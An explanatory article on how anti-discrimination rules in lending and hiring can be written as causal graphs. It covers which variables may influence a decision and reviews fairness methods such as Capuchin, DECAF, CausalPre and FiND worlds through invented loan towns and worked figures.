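# Anti-discrimination rules written as causal graphs: which variables may influence a decision, and how the graph is drawn, learned and reviewed

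## Discrimination rules and causal graphs: the background

Anti-discrimination law forbids lenders, employers and other institutions from basing decisions about people on protected attributes, such as sex and race. Most decisions rest on other information, such as income, schooling or address, much of which differs between women and men or between people of different races. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It can show which of these variables influence one another and the decision, and which of those influences a rule allows. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew such diagrams in the early 1920s, and social scientists, epidemiologists and computer scientists later adopted them.

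### What the law forbids

There are two kinds of discrimination in American law. The first, disparate treatment, means basing a decision about someone on a protected attribute, as when a bank refuses a woman a loan because she is a woman. Under *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the federal statute on employment, a worker need only show that the attribute was one motivating factor, even if the employer had others.

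Disparate impact covers a practice that does not mention the protected attribute but burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), holding that Title VII bars a requirement that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrable relation to job performance, whatever the employer intended.

This justification is called business necessity. Once a worker proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, though Title VII has a separate, narrow exception for jobs in which sex, religion or national origin is a genuine qualification.

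European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), on equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, defines both without mentioning intention. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than another in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the criterion and the means are appropriate and necessary.

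How far disparate impact applies depends on the statute, and for American credit this is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the federal lending rules in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit against the change.

### A lender that never sees sex

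An invented town has one lender and two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside. A thousand women and a thousand men apply for the same loan. Five variables describe each case: sex (S), income (M, high or low), neighbourhood (N), the lender's decision (D) and later repayment (R).

Women in the town earn less: 40% of the women who apply have a high income, against 60% of the men. Riverside has a large housing co-operative that admits only women, so 80% of the women live in Riverside and 80% of the men in Hillside. Among applicants of the same sex, income and neighbourhood are unrelated. The lender does not ask for anyone's sex, and approves applications at these rates:

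| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 70% |
| Low income | 20% | 10% |

The result is 540 approvals among the men and 360 among the women.

This lender has deleted sex from its data, but it still marks applicants down for living where most of the women live. An applicant's sex can be guessed from neighbourhood alone with 80% accuracy. Neighbourhood is therefore a proxy, a variable that can stand in for the protected attribute because it carries information about it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that deleting the protected attribute, usually called "fairness through unawareness", is ineffective because the other features already encode it.

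Real proxies can be much weaker than this one. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) tested how well credit data predict gender after the gender column is removed. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status, and the best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A score like this means the data reveal only a little about any single applicant's gender, but that can still shift approval rates over thousands of applications. A lender that holds no record of sex also cannot check how its decisions affect women and men. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, argued that collecting protected data responsibly may reduce discrimination.

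### The town as a graph

The causal graph of this town has five arrows:

S → M, S → N, M → D, N → D, M → R

An arrow from one variable to another means that the second would change if someone changed the first and held every other variable in the diagram fixed. The variable at the tail is a *parent* of the variable at the head, so the parents of the decision are income and neighbourhood. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the analyst includes. Sex affects neighbourhood through the co-operative's admission policy, so adding that policy to the diagram would replace the arrow from sex to neighbourhood with two arrows, one from sex to the policy and one from the policy to neighbourhood.

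Missing arrows matter at least as much as drawn ones. Leaving out S → D amounts to a strong claim that, at a given income and in a given neighbourhood, the applicant's sex makes no difference to the lender's decision. Such a diagram is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Two directed paths run from sex to the decision, S → M → D and S → N → D. The variables in the middle, income and neighbourhood, are *mediators*.

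Variables can also be correlated without a directed path between them. In the town, 90% of people with a high income and 60% of people with a low income would repay the loan, wherever they live. If everyone received a loan, 76.8% of Hillside applicants and 73.2% of Riverside applicants would repay. Neighbourhood does not influence repayment. The difference arises because sex is a *common cause* of neighbourhood and income. Hillside has more men, men in the town more often have high incomes, and income affects repayment.

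The difference disappears among people with high incomes, since 90% of them would repay in either neighbourhood. It also disappears among people with low incomes, of whom 60% would repay in either. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, meaning here that once income is known, knowing the neighbourhood does not help predict repayment. Likewise, the decision is independent of sex given income and neighbourhood, written D ⊥ S | M, N. A graph implies a set of such independencies, and anyone with suitable data can test them.

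An *intervention*, written with the do-operator, sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. P(D = approve | N = Hillside) is the approval rate among people who live in Hillside, which is 53.6% in the town. P(D = approve | do(N = Hillside)) is the rate that would result if someone moved every applicant to Hillside and left their incomes unchanged. To calculate it, the analyst erases the arrow from sex to neighbourhood on the graph, sets everyone's neighbourhood to Hillside, and follows the remaining arrows forward, which gives 50%.

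For Riverside, the observed rate is 36.4% and the rate under intervention is 40%. The observed gap between the neighbourhoods is therefore 17.2 points, while the effect of neighbourhood on the decision is 10 points. The other 7.2 points come from the higher incomes in Hillside.

### Why approval rates do not reveal the route

The lender approves 54% of men and 36% of women, a gap of 18 points. With the full graph and its numbers, the gap is easy to divide. Giving the women the men's incomes, while leaving them in their own neighbourhoods, would raise their approval rate by 12 points. Giving them the men's neighbourhoods would add the other 6. (The parts add up so neatly because a Hillside address is worth ten points at either income. Real lending models are rarely so obliging.)

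Without the graph, an auditor who has only the two approval rates cannot tell very different lenders apart. A lender could accept 54% of the men and 36% of the women by approving 90% of applicants with high incomes and nobody else, by ignoring income and approving 60% of applicants from Hillside and 30% from Riverside, or by drawing lots with better odds for men. The lottery is disparate treatment in its plainest form, while most people would call the income-only rule ordinary underwriting.

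Equal rates do not rule out discrimination either. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, and the two biases then cancel out in the totals.

The best-known real case is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, but within departments the rates were about the same. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) presents the case as a graph with one mediator, the applicant's choice of department. The overall comparison mixes the direct path from gender to admission with the path through department choice, while comparing within departments leaves only the direct path. On that comparison, the departments did not discriminate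 directly by gender, but it remains open whether the university should have accepted the path through department choice.

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, attempted the same division for race in 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State. Lenders denied Black applicants 7.9 percentage points more often. Rajamanickam attributed about 77% of that gap to financial mediators, such as the ratio of debt to income, and the remaining 23% to a direct path from race to denial. The gap is a simple count, but the split is much less secure because it assumes that the denial rate observed among applicants with given finances is the rate those finances would produce. That assumption fails if something unrecorded affects both the finances and the decision, and Rajamanickam's own graph contains such variables, including inherited wealth.

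### Decision, true outcome and label

Researchers use the word "outcome" for at least three different things, and a graph changes its meaning with each.

The decision D is what the lender does, and the true outcome R is what the lender is trying to predict. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) uses separate symbols for granting a loan and repaying it. In the town, R is whether the applicant would repay if granted the loan, so it has a value even for applicants the lender turns away. The arrow M → D describes how the lender makes decisions, while M → R describes borrowers' ability to repay. The graph has an arrow from N to D but none from N to R, so this lender penalises Riverside for something that has no effect on repayment.

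A machine-learning model learns to reproduce the recorded label. If a bank uses its loan officers' past decisions as the label, the model will learn the officers' habits, good and bad. Repayment records come closer to R, but they exist only for people who received a loan, a problem known as selective labels.

The distortion can be large. Among the town's approved applicants, 86% of the men and 84% of the women repay, so the rates look nearly equal. Among all applicants, the figures would be 78% and 72%. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that a fairness measure computed only on accepted applicants can show no disparity even when the whole population has one. Their strongest example is equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. The disparity among accepted applicants is always zero,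 because all of them were approved. Yet the town's lender approves 59.5% of the men who would repay and only 42% of the women who would. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found the same kind of error in evaluations of credit algorithms, where tests on approved applicants misrepresent both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

Even where a record exists, it may be wrong. Some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banking institutions. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so these measures understate how reliably people in those communities repay.

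A rule against discrimination restricts the parents of one node, called here the outcome node. This node is either the decision or the recorded label that a model learns to reproduce. It is not the true outcome, such as whether a borrower falls behind on payments, because a regulator can tell a lender what to consider but can't control what causes people to fall behind.

### What does influence a decision and what may

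The five-arrow graph of the town is a *descriptive graph*. It shows which variables actually influence which others, and evidence could prove it wrong. A *policy graph* has the same variables, but its arrows into the outcome node stand for permissions. Suppose the town's rule permits lenders to use income and forbids them to use neighbourhood. The policy graph then keeps M → D and drops N → D. It also keeps S → N, because a rule for lenders does not change who lives where.

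The lender breaks the rule because the arrow N → D appears in the graph of its actual decisions but not in the policy graph. The lender could ignore income without breaking the rule, because the policy permits using income but does not require it.

The shape of the descriptive graph does not determine which arrows the policy should keep. Binkyte and colleagues give a hiring example in which an applicant's political belief affects both home address and community service, and the employer considers both. The two paths have the same shape in the graph, but Binkyte and colleagues call community service an "explaining" variable and address a "proxy", because an employer can justify a disparity by community service but typically not by address. No amount of hiring data would supply that judgement about justification. Whether a given employer looks at addresses, however, is a question of fact that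 a statute cannot settle.

If the lender in the town complied with the rule, it would still approve men more often than women. Suppose it dropped neighbourhood and approved 75% of applicants with high incomes and 15% of those with low incomes. It would then accept 51% of the men and 39% of the women. The remaining 12-point gap is due entirely to income, and it is lawful under this rule only because the rule's author chose to let income influence the decision.

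## The rule as a graph: only permitted variables point to the decision

To turn "lenders may use income but not neighbourhood" into a rule about graphs, someone has to put every variable into one of four classes. Protected attributes such as sex form one class. Permitted variables may influence the decision even if the protected attribute affects them, and forbidden variables may not influence it. That leaves neutral variables, which the protected attribute does not affect at all, such as the central bank's interest rate on the day someone applies. The rule is that every parent of the outcome node must be permitted or neutral:

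Pa(D) ⊆ A ∪ W

Pa(D) stands for the parents of the decision, A for the permitted variables and W for the neutral ones. No arrow may go from sex or any forbidden variable into the decision.

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, stated the rule in this form for the label in a set of training data. A legislature, court or institution has to choose whether a variable is permitted or forbidden, but calling it neutral is a claim of fact. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) loosely describes neutral attributes as "neither sensitive nor causally relevant to fairness", but the proof by Zheng and colleagues requires that no directed path run from a protected attribute to a neutral variable. For example, the size of a loan isn't neutral if women ask for smaller loans because they are women, and someone must then decide whether lenders may consider it.

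### Holding the permitted variables fixed

The rule on parents guarantees a property called justifiable fairness, which Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, defined through interventions. They began with a simpler notion. Take any set of variables K that leaves out the protected attribute S and the algorithm's output O. The algorithm is *K-fair* if, for every setting k of those variables and every output o,

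Pr(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = Pr(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

An algorithm is K-fair if, once the variables in K are fixed, switching everyone's sex does not change the approval rate. It is *justifiably fair* if it is K-fair for every K that includes all the permitted variables.

Holding the permitted variables fixed blocks any influence that passes through them, so any remaining difference must come through another path. In the town with Hillside and Riverside, income is permitted. Suppose an experimenter gives every applicant a high income and then switches their sex, letting neighbourhood change with sex as it normally does. The lender approves 78% of the applicants when they are men and 80% of them live in Hillside, but 72% when they are women and 80% live in Riverside. Approval still differs by sex with income fixed, so the lender is not justifiably fair.

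The definition also covers every larger set K because differences can cancel out in the overall rate. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college in which department A accepts only qualified men and department B only qualified women. If half of each sex apply to each department, and half of all applicants are qualified, the college accepts a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women. Switching sex leaves the overall rate unchanged. But if the department is fixed at A, the college accepts half of the men and none of the women.

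If no variable is permitted, the algorithm must be K-fair for every possible K. Salimi and colleagues call this condition interventional fairness and consider it too restrictive for practical use. Berkeley's 1973 admissions would fail it because of the path through department choice. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that permitting features can improve predictions but makes fairness computationally harder to achieve, because the algorithm has to satisfy more comparisons between interventions.

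All these comparisons concern rates in a population, so they can miss discrimination against individuals. For example, a college could toss a secret coin for each applicant, accepting men on heads and women on tails. Half of each sex would get in, so the college would satisfy the formula, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. If the records include the coin, K can include it too, and the college then fails the formula. The college violates the rule on parents either way, because the graph has an arrow directly from sex to admission.

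### Two colleges that mislead the auditor

Salimi and colleagues built two examples to show how misleading ordinary comparisons of rates can be. In one, College I has two departments, and both choose applicants by their hobbies, which differ between men and women. The college allows an applicant's choice of department to influence admission, but it does not allow hobbies to do so. The application shares below follow from the admission rates.

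| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Department B | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Whole college | 100% | 32% | 100% | 32% |

Men and women have the same overall chance of admission, 32%, because each sex applies mostly to the department that prefers the other. An auditor who looks only at the totals would clear the college. With the department fixed at A, however, the chance is 80% for men and 20% for women, so College I is not justifiably fair. The graph shows this without any arithmetic, because it has an arrow from hobbies, a forbidden variable, to admission.

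Comparing admission rates within departments would have revealed the discrimination at College I. The same comparison found no discrimination in the Berkeley departments, but it can also suggest discrimination where there is none. College II admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half the applicants of each sex are qualified. Yet women have a lower admission rate than men in both departments, at 80% versus 100% in department A and 20% versus 44.4% in department B.

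In College II, half of the women apply to each department, and most of the qualified women choose A. Only a tenth of the men apply to A, but all of them are qualified. Because department choice depends on both sex and qualification, sex and qualification are correlated among applicants to the same department, even though they are unrelated in the population. Assigning applicants to departments without regard to either would remove that correlation, and each department would then admit half of the men and half of the women, so College II is justifiably fair.

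### Paths and parents

These experiments are unnecessary if the graph is known. Under Theorem 3.5 in *Capuchin*, an algorithm is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome passes through at least one permitted variable. Anyone can check this condition by looking at the graph.

This follows from the definition, in which any set K includes all the permitted variables. Fixing those variables removes the arrows into them, which cuts every path that passes through one. If every directed path from sex to the outcome passes through a permitted variable, none remains, so switching sex cannot change the outcome.

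The converse also requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from coincidence. Suppose one path from sex to the outcome avoids all the permitted variables. If we fix every variable off that path, sex can affect the outcome only along it. Faithfulness rules out a coincidental cancellation, so the outcome changes with sex and the algorithm fails.

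The rule on parents implies that every directed path from sex to the decision passes through a permitted variable. The last variable before the decision on such a path is a parent of the decision. It cannot be sex, which may not be a parent, or a neutral variable, which sex does not affect, so it must be a permitted variable.

The implication does not run the other way. Imagine a town where women earn less and people live wherever they can afford to, so that sex affects neighbourhood only through income. The lender looks at nothing except neighbourhood:

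S → M → N → D

Income is permitted and neighbourhood is forbidden. The only directed path from sex to the decision passes through income, so this lender is justifiably fair by Theorem 3.5. The lender still breaks the rule on the decision's parents, because neighbourhood points to the decision.

The better answer depends on why the rule's author forbade neighbourhood. If the only worry was that neighbourhood carries an effect of sex that does not pass through income, the lender has done nothing wrong, and banning neighbourhood may make its decisions somewhat less accurate for no gain. But a legislature that tells lenders not to use neighbourhood probably does not want to excuse those who show that incomes explain who lives where. The stricter rule is also easier to enforce, because a reviewer mainly needs to know which variables the lender uses. To apply the rule on paths, the reviewer must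 know all the arrows between sex and those variables.

### A test that needs no drawing

Often nobody knows the full graph, so Salimi and colleagues looked for a condition that people could test using only data and a list of permitted variables.

Their Theorem 3.7 uses the *Markov boundary* of the outcome, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting it. If the boundary contains only permitted variables, the algorithm is justifiably fair. An algorithm's output normally has no effects in the graph, so its boundary consists of the inputs the algorithm actually uses. The theorem is therefore close to the rule on parents, except that it has no neutral class.

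College II shows why Zheng and colleagues' neutral class is useful. Admission there depends on qualification, which sex does not affect. Salimi and colleagues sort variables only into permitted and forbidden, and in this example they permit only department, so qualification counts as forbidden. College II therefore fails the condition in Theorem 3.7, although it meets the one in Theorem 3.5. The condition in Theorem 3.7 is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not show that the college is unfair. With the extra class, qualification becomes a neutral parent and College II passes.

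A trained model reproduces a label, so it would be more convenient to test the label before training anything. Corollary 3.8 does this. Write Y for the label, I for the forbidden variables and A for the permitted ones. A model trained on data that include all the permitted variables is justifiably fair if

Y ⊥ I | A

This means that among people with the same values of the permitted variables, the forbidden variables do not help predict the label. The protected attribute must count as forbidden, or the test would miss a label that depends directly on sex. The first town's past decisions fail the test as training data, because neighbourhood still helps predict the decision among people with the same income.

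The corollary has a second version that concerns only the columns used in training. Deleting the forbidden columns always satisfies it, because only permitted columns remain. Salimi and colleagues call this naive, because dropping even one forbidden variable can reduce accuracy and because an institution that publishes a dataset may have to include every column. Their system inserts and removes records until the independence holds. On *Adult*, a census dataset often used to predict who earns more than $50,000, one version of the system removed almost half of the discrimination and reduced accuracy by 1%.

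A missing arrow can be expressed as a constraint on a database. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) illustrates this with College I, where removing the arrow from hobbies to admission corresponds to requiring that admission be independent of sex and hobbies among applicants to the same department. Data engineers can change the training data to meet this constraint, even though they can't control society's causal graph.

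Two assumptions carry most of the weight. Salimi and colleagues assume a "reasonable" classifier, meaning one whose predicted probabilities roughly match those in its training data:

Pr(O = 1 | X = x) ≈ Pr(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X stands for the model's inputs. If a model departs far from its data, clean data guarantee nothing about it.

Tests that don't require drawing the graph also assume that the data include every common cause of the variables in it. Suppose inherited wealth raises income and makes the lender more likely to approve a loan, but isn't recorded. Women who reach a high income despite lower wages may then have more inherited wealth, on average, than men with the same income. The lender would then seem to favour women among high earners, although it never considers sex. The hidden variable could also offset a real penalty against women and let a discriminatory lender pass the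 test.

### Sixteen points in a second town

A second invented town has the same five arrows as the first but a harsher lender. Sixty per cent of the men who apply have high incomes, against 40% of the women. One of its neighbourhoods, Eastside, is home to 20% of the men and 50% of the women. Income and neighbourhood are again unrelated among people of the same sex. The lender approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes, and takes 20 percentage points off either rate for anyone in Eastside. The approval rates are:

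Men: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56

Women: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The town's rule permits income and forbids neighbourhood, so the policy graph has no arrow N → D. If the lender stops penalising Eastside and changes nothing else, it approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Of the original 16-point gap, 6 points came through the forbidden arrow, and the other 10 come through income, which the rule permits.

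The lender could comply in other ways. After deleting the arrow it still has to put some value where neighbourhood used to be, and treating everyone as living outside Eastside is only the most generous choice. It could draw a neighbourhood at random for each applicant from the town as a whole. Or it could train a new model on its past decisions with income as the only input. With equal numbers of men and women, the results are:

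| Lender's method | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | All applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the Eastside penalty | 56% | 40% | 16 points | 48% |
| Nobody pays the penalty | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
| Neighbourhood drawn at random | 53% | 43% | 10 points | 48% |
| New model trained on income alone | 53.12% | 42.88% | 10.24 points | 48% |

The extra 0.24 points in the last row come from the forbidden variable's influence on past decisions. In those decisions, 32% of high-income applicants lived in Eastside, against 38% of low-income applicants, because more of the low earners are women. Averaged over each group, the Eastside penalty was therefore 6.4 points for high earners and 7.6 for low earners. A model trained only on income learns approval rates of 73.6% and 22.4%. The difference is 51.2 points, rather than the 50 points the lender gave for high income,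 because the learned income effect includes a small part of the neighbourhood effect.

The new model is still justifiably fair by the definitions above, because income is the decision's only parent and fixing income leaves no difference between men and women. The rule restricts which variables may influence a decision, not how much weight each one gets, so a lender can overweight income without breaking the rule.

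The rule also doesn't limit the gap in approval rates. If the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance under the new model is above 50%, it will approve every high-income applicant and nobody else, which means 60% of the men and 40% of the women. This 20-point gap is wider than the original one, even though the lender no longer uses neighbourhood.

### Deleting arrows from a descriptive graph

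The same steps work on a graph of any size. Deleting every arrow from a protected attribute or a forbidden variable into the outcome node, and leaving all other arrows in place, turns the descriptive graph into a policy graph.

Zheng and colleagues write this as an edit to a probability distribution. Let V be all the variables other than the label, and Pa(Y) the label's parents. The original data follow

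P(V) × P(Y | Pa(Y))

and the edited data follow

P(V) × P(Y | Pa(Y) without protected or forbidden variables)

Only the second factor changes. The edited data have as many women in Eastside and as many women with low incomes as before, but neighbourhood is no longer used to assign the label.

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, put arrow deletion to work in a system that generates artificial records. *DECAF* is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake records while another tries to tell them from real ones. The producing network has a separate part for each variable, and each part reads only that variable's parents in a causal graph. To delete an arrow, the user leaves the trained network alone and feeds the relevant part a surrogate value, either fixed or drawn at random. These are the second and third rows of the loan table. The artificial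 person keeps their real neighbourhood in the finished record, and only the calculation of the label uses the surrogate.

This allowed van Breugel and colleagues to translate fairness definitions into lists of arrows. For the loan graph, the translation runs as follows:

- Fairness through unawareness deletes only the arrow from sex to the decision. There is none, so nothing changes.
- Conditional fairness, with income as the permitted explanation, deletes N → D.
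- Demographic parity, which demands equal approval rates, deletes both N → D and M → D. The lender has no information left about applicants and has to decide by lot.

Under its conditional definition, *DECAF* deletes the arrow to the decision from any variable that remains correlated with the protected attribute once the permitted variables are known, whatever the source of the correlation. It therefore removes more arrows than a rule based on directed paths. For example, region of birth may influence both a person's religion and their accent, so an employer who dislikes an accent may reject mostly people of one faith, although religion does not cause accent. The rule on parents, with neutral variables defined by directed paths, would let the employer use accent unless someone had classed it as forbidden, whereas *DECAF* would delete the arrow from accent unless someone had classed it as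 permitted.

On *Adult*, van Breugel and colleagues trained a classifier on the artificial records and measured the difference in its rate of positive predictions between women and men. The difference was 0.198 with no arrows deleted, 0.039 under conditional fairness and 0.001 under demographic parity. Predictive performance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.781 to 0.769 under conditional fairness and to 0.672 under demographic parity. Conditional fairness thus removed most of the gap with little loss of performance, while removing almost all of it lowered performance much more.

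*DECAF* needs a causal graph before it can delete arrows. *CausalPre*, by Zheng and colleagues, avoids this requirement by treating every permitted or neutral variable as a possible parent of the label, without first checking which ones influence it. This may add arrows that the descriptive graph lacks, but the policy allows all of them. The system then estimates the label from the permitted and neutral variables alone, as the new model in the second town did with income.

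It is also meant to leave everything else in the data unchanged, which methods that only enforce an independence may fail to do. Zheng and colleagues give the example of hiring records for manual labour, in which employers preferred men regardless of strength. Altering the records until every man is strong and every woman weak would make hiring independent of sex among equally strong applicants, but the records would no longer describe the real applicants.

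*CausalPre* finished in under two minutes in its largest test on real data, a census dataset of 196,130 people with 28 attributes. Zheng and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a favourable prediction for people from different groups with the same permitted attributes. Discrimination fell by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network, while predictive performance dropped by less than 0.7%. The theorems guarantee complete removal for a "reasonable" classifier, so the remaining discrimination shows how far a real classifier can be from meeting that condition. Zheng and colleagues think the results vary because more powerful models pick up finer correlations, including spurious ones.

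The method can be used with several kinds of generator. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied *DECAF*'s three sets of deletions to nine generators in 2,520 runs. Some were adversarial networks like *DECAF*, and others were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records. The rest build a table from noisy counts of pairs of columns, a technique popular with agencies that must protect privacy. Those generators have no arrows to delete, because a pair of columns has no direction. Golob and colleagues instead stopped them from measuring any pair that would complete a forbidden route from the protected attribute to the label. The PreFair system had done this in 2023 for one such generator and one fairness definition.

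The deletions reduced the gap in all three families, though the results varied a good deal between datasets. For the diffusion models:

| | Gap on *Adult* | Performance on *Adult* | Gap on COMPAS | Performance on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| Unawareness | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| Demographic parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |

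COMPAS is a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida, with reoffending within two years as the label. A gap of 0.137 remained on this dataset after deleting every directed path from the protected attributes, which should have left little or no gap. The graph, which Golob and colleagues drew by hand, may be wrong, or the attributes may be correlated with the label through routes other than directed paths. Some of the gap may also be noise, since the classifier scored 0.515, barely better than guessing.

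Deleting an arrow after training can reduce predictive performance, because the network then has to produce a label for combinations of values that may not have appeared together in training. A generator that leaves out a pair of columns from the start avoids this problem. Under conditional fairness, Golob and colleagues found that each deleted arrow reduced predictive performance about two and a half times as much as each excluded connection between columns.

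Adjusting the classifier's predictions afterwards can work better than deletion. On COMPAS, a standard adjustment reduced the gap to 0.023, compared with 0.148 for the best deletion tested. But anyone who downloads a published dataset can skip that adjustment, whereas a deletion made inside the generator is already reflected in the data.

### A world in which sex has no effect

A policy graph with permitted variables lets sex affect the decision through those variables. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) would allow no such effect. They start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Under a law that protects an attribute, they argue, that attribute must not make people unequal, so its consequences should not either. They would base decisions on a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, in which protected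 attributes have no causal effect on the target, directly or through other variables.

The rule on parents could achieve this only by forbidding every variable that sex affects, which in the loan towns would rule out both income and neighbourhood. Bothmann and colleagues instead remove the arrows S → M and S → N and keep M → D and N → D. The lender can still consider income, but income no longer depends on sex.

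*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) proposed a way to construct a FiND world from real data. Each woman keeps her rank among women and receives the value that a man of the same rank among men has. For example, a woman with more savings than 70% of women her age gets the savings of a man with more than 70% of men that age. The same procedure adjusts the target, and a model then trains on the adjusted records. *Counterfactual fairness*, a better-known idea, concerns what would have happened to the same woman had she been a man in the real world, whereas in the FiND world she remains a woman but this has no consequences for the target.

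There is more than one such world. The lender would approve 56% of both sexes if the women in the second town had the men's incomes and addresses, and 40% if the men had the women's. Bothmann and colleagues regard men and women as equally valid reference groups for removing the effect of gender. In their experiments, the choice mainly moved everyone's predictions up or down together, a shift that could decide whether an applicant gets a loan.

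Bothmann and colleagues reject exceptions for particular paths because they think many current laws forbid distinctions based on a protected attribute, whatever path the effect takes. That reading fits the ban on disparate treatment better than the law on disparate impact, under which business necessity can excuse some indirect effects. The European directive has a similar exception.

The FiND world also changes the true outcome, which no rule for lenders can do. With men as the reference group, the repayment rate for women in the first town becomes 78%, the same as the men's, instead of their actual 72%. Bothmann and colleagues argue that society as a whole, not the individual, should bear the consequences of such a disadvantage. But a lender that relied on the higher figure would bear them first, because 28% of the women would still fail to repay.

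## Permitted variables, proxies and disputed cases

The rule on parents has no effect until someone decides which variables are permitted, such as income, and which are forbidden, such as neighbourhood. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a permitted variable a *resolving variable*, meaning one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". They call a forbidden variable a *proxy*, meaning an effect of the protected attribute that people have decided should not influence the decision, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home.

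Their definition of a proxy combines a fact, that the variable carries information about the protected attribute, with a judgement, that its influence on the decision is forbidden. But permitted variables can carry such information too. In the first loan town, anyone who guessed that high earners were men and low earners were women would be right 60% of the time. Income is therefore a weak proxy for sex, even though the rule permits it. It is clearer to use "proxy" for the fact and "forbidden" for the judgement.

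### Variables that nobody has labelled

Suppose women in the town ask for smaller loans because they are women, and nobody has said whether lenders may consider loan size. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two defaults. Under the skeptic viewpoint, every directed path from the protected attribute to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, so the lender may not use loan size. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, so the lender may use it.

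The rule on parents is sceptical, because it allows a variable only after someone has classed it as permitted or neutral. With hundreds of inputs, the choice of default matters a good deal, because it determines whether the lender must argue for each input or, under a benevolent rule, the regulator must find the bad ones.

Finding them may not be enough, because deleting a forbidden column does not always remove its influence. Imagine an employer whose written test costs applicants five points if they speak another language at home, whatever their aptitude. If the employer deletes the language column, the five points are still missing from the score. Kilbertus and colleagues would instead give the model the language column and let it cancel the effect. Their condition for a forbidden variable P is that, for any two values p and p′,

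P(D | do(P = p)) = P(D | do(P = p′))

If speaking another language at home changes the test score X by β points, the employer can meet this condition by basing its decision on X − βP. Here β is −5, so the employer adds five points for applicants who speak another language at home. Changing an applicant's language then no longer changes the decision, but the adjustment breaks the rule on parents because language now has an arrow into the decision.

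The correction has to use the effect of language itself, which may differ from the average gap between language groups. If national origin also affects scores through schooling, the gap includes that effect too, and adding back the whole gap would overcorrect for language.

Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that it is not always possible to tell from data alone whether a predictor discriminates, even when everyone agrees on the labels. They constructed two scenarios with identical data. In one, a permitted variable carries all the influence of the protected attribute on the score. In the other, the score adds the protected attribute directly to a different variable, and the total always equals the permitted variable. This coincidence violates faithfulness, but they argue that such violations arise naturally in predictors because designers tune them so that influences cancel.

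### Proxies that are not effects

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, argue that a proxy for a protected attribute need not be an effect of it. Their example is the religion of an applicant's parents, which predicts the applicant's religion very well but is one of its causes. A proxy can also share a cause with the protected attribute, as accent does with religion when region of birth influences both.

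The rule on parents handles these cases badly. An applicant's religion has no effect on the parents' religion, so the rule treats the parents' religion as neutral and a lender could use it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem with a mother's race, and proposes that the list of protected attributes should normally include the causes of anything already on it. This covers the parents' religion, and also accent if region of birth is on the list.

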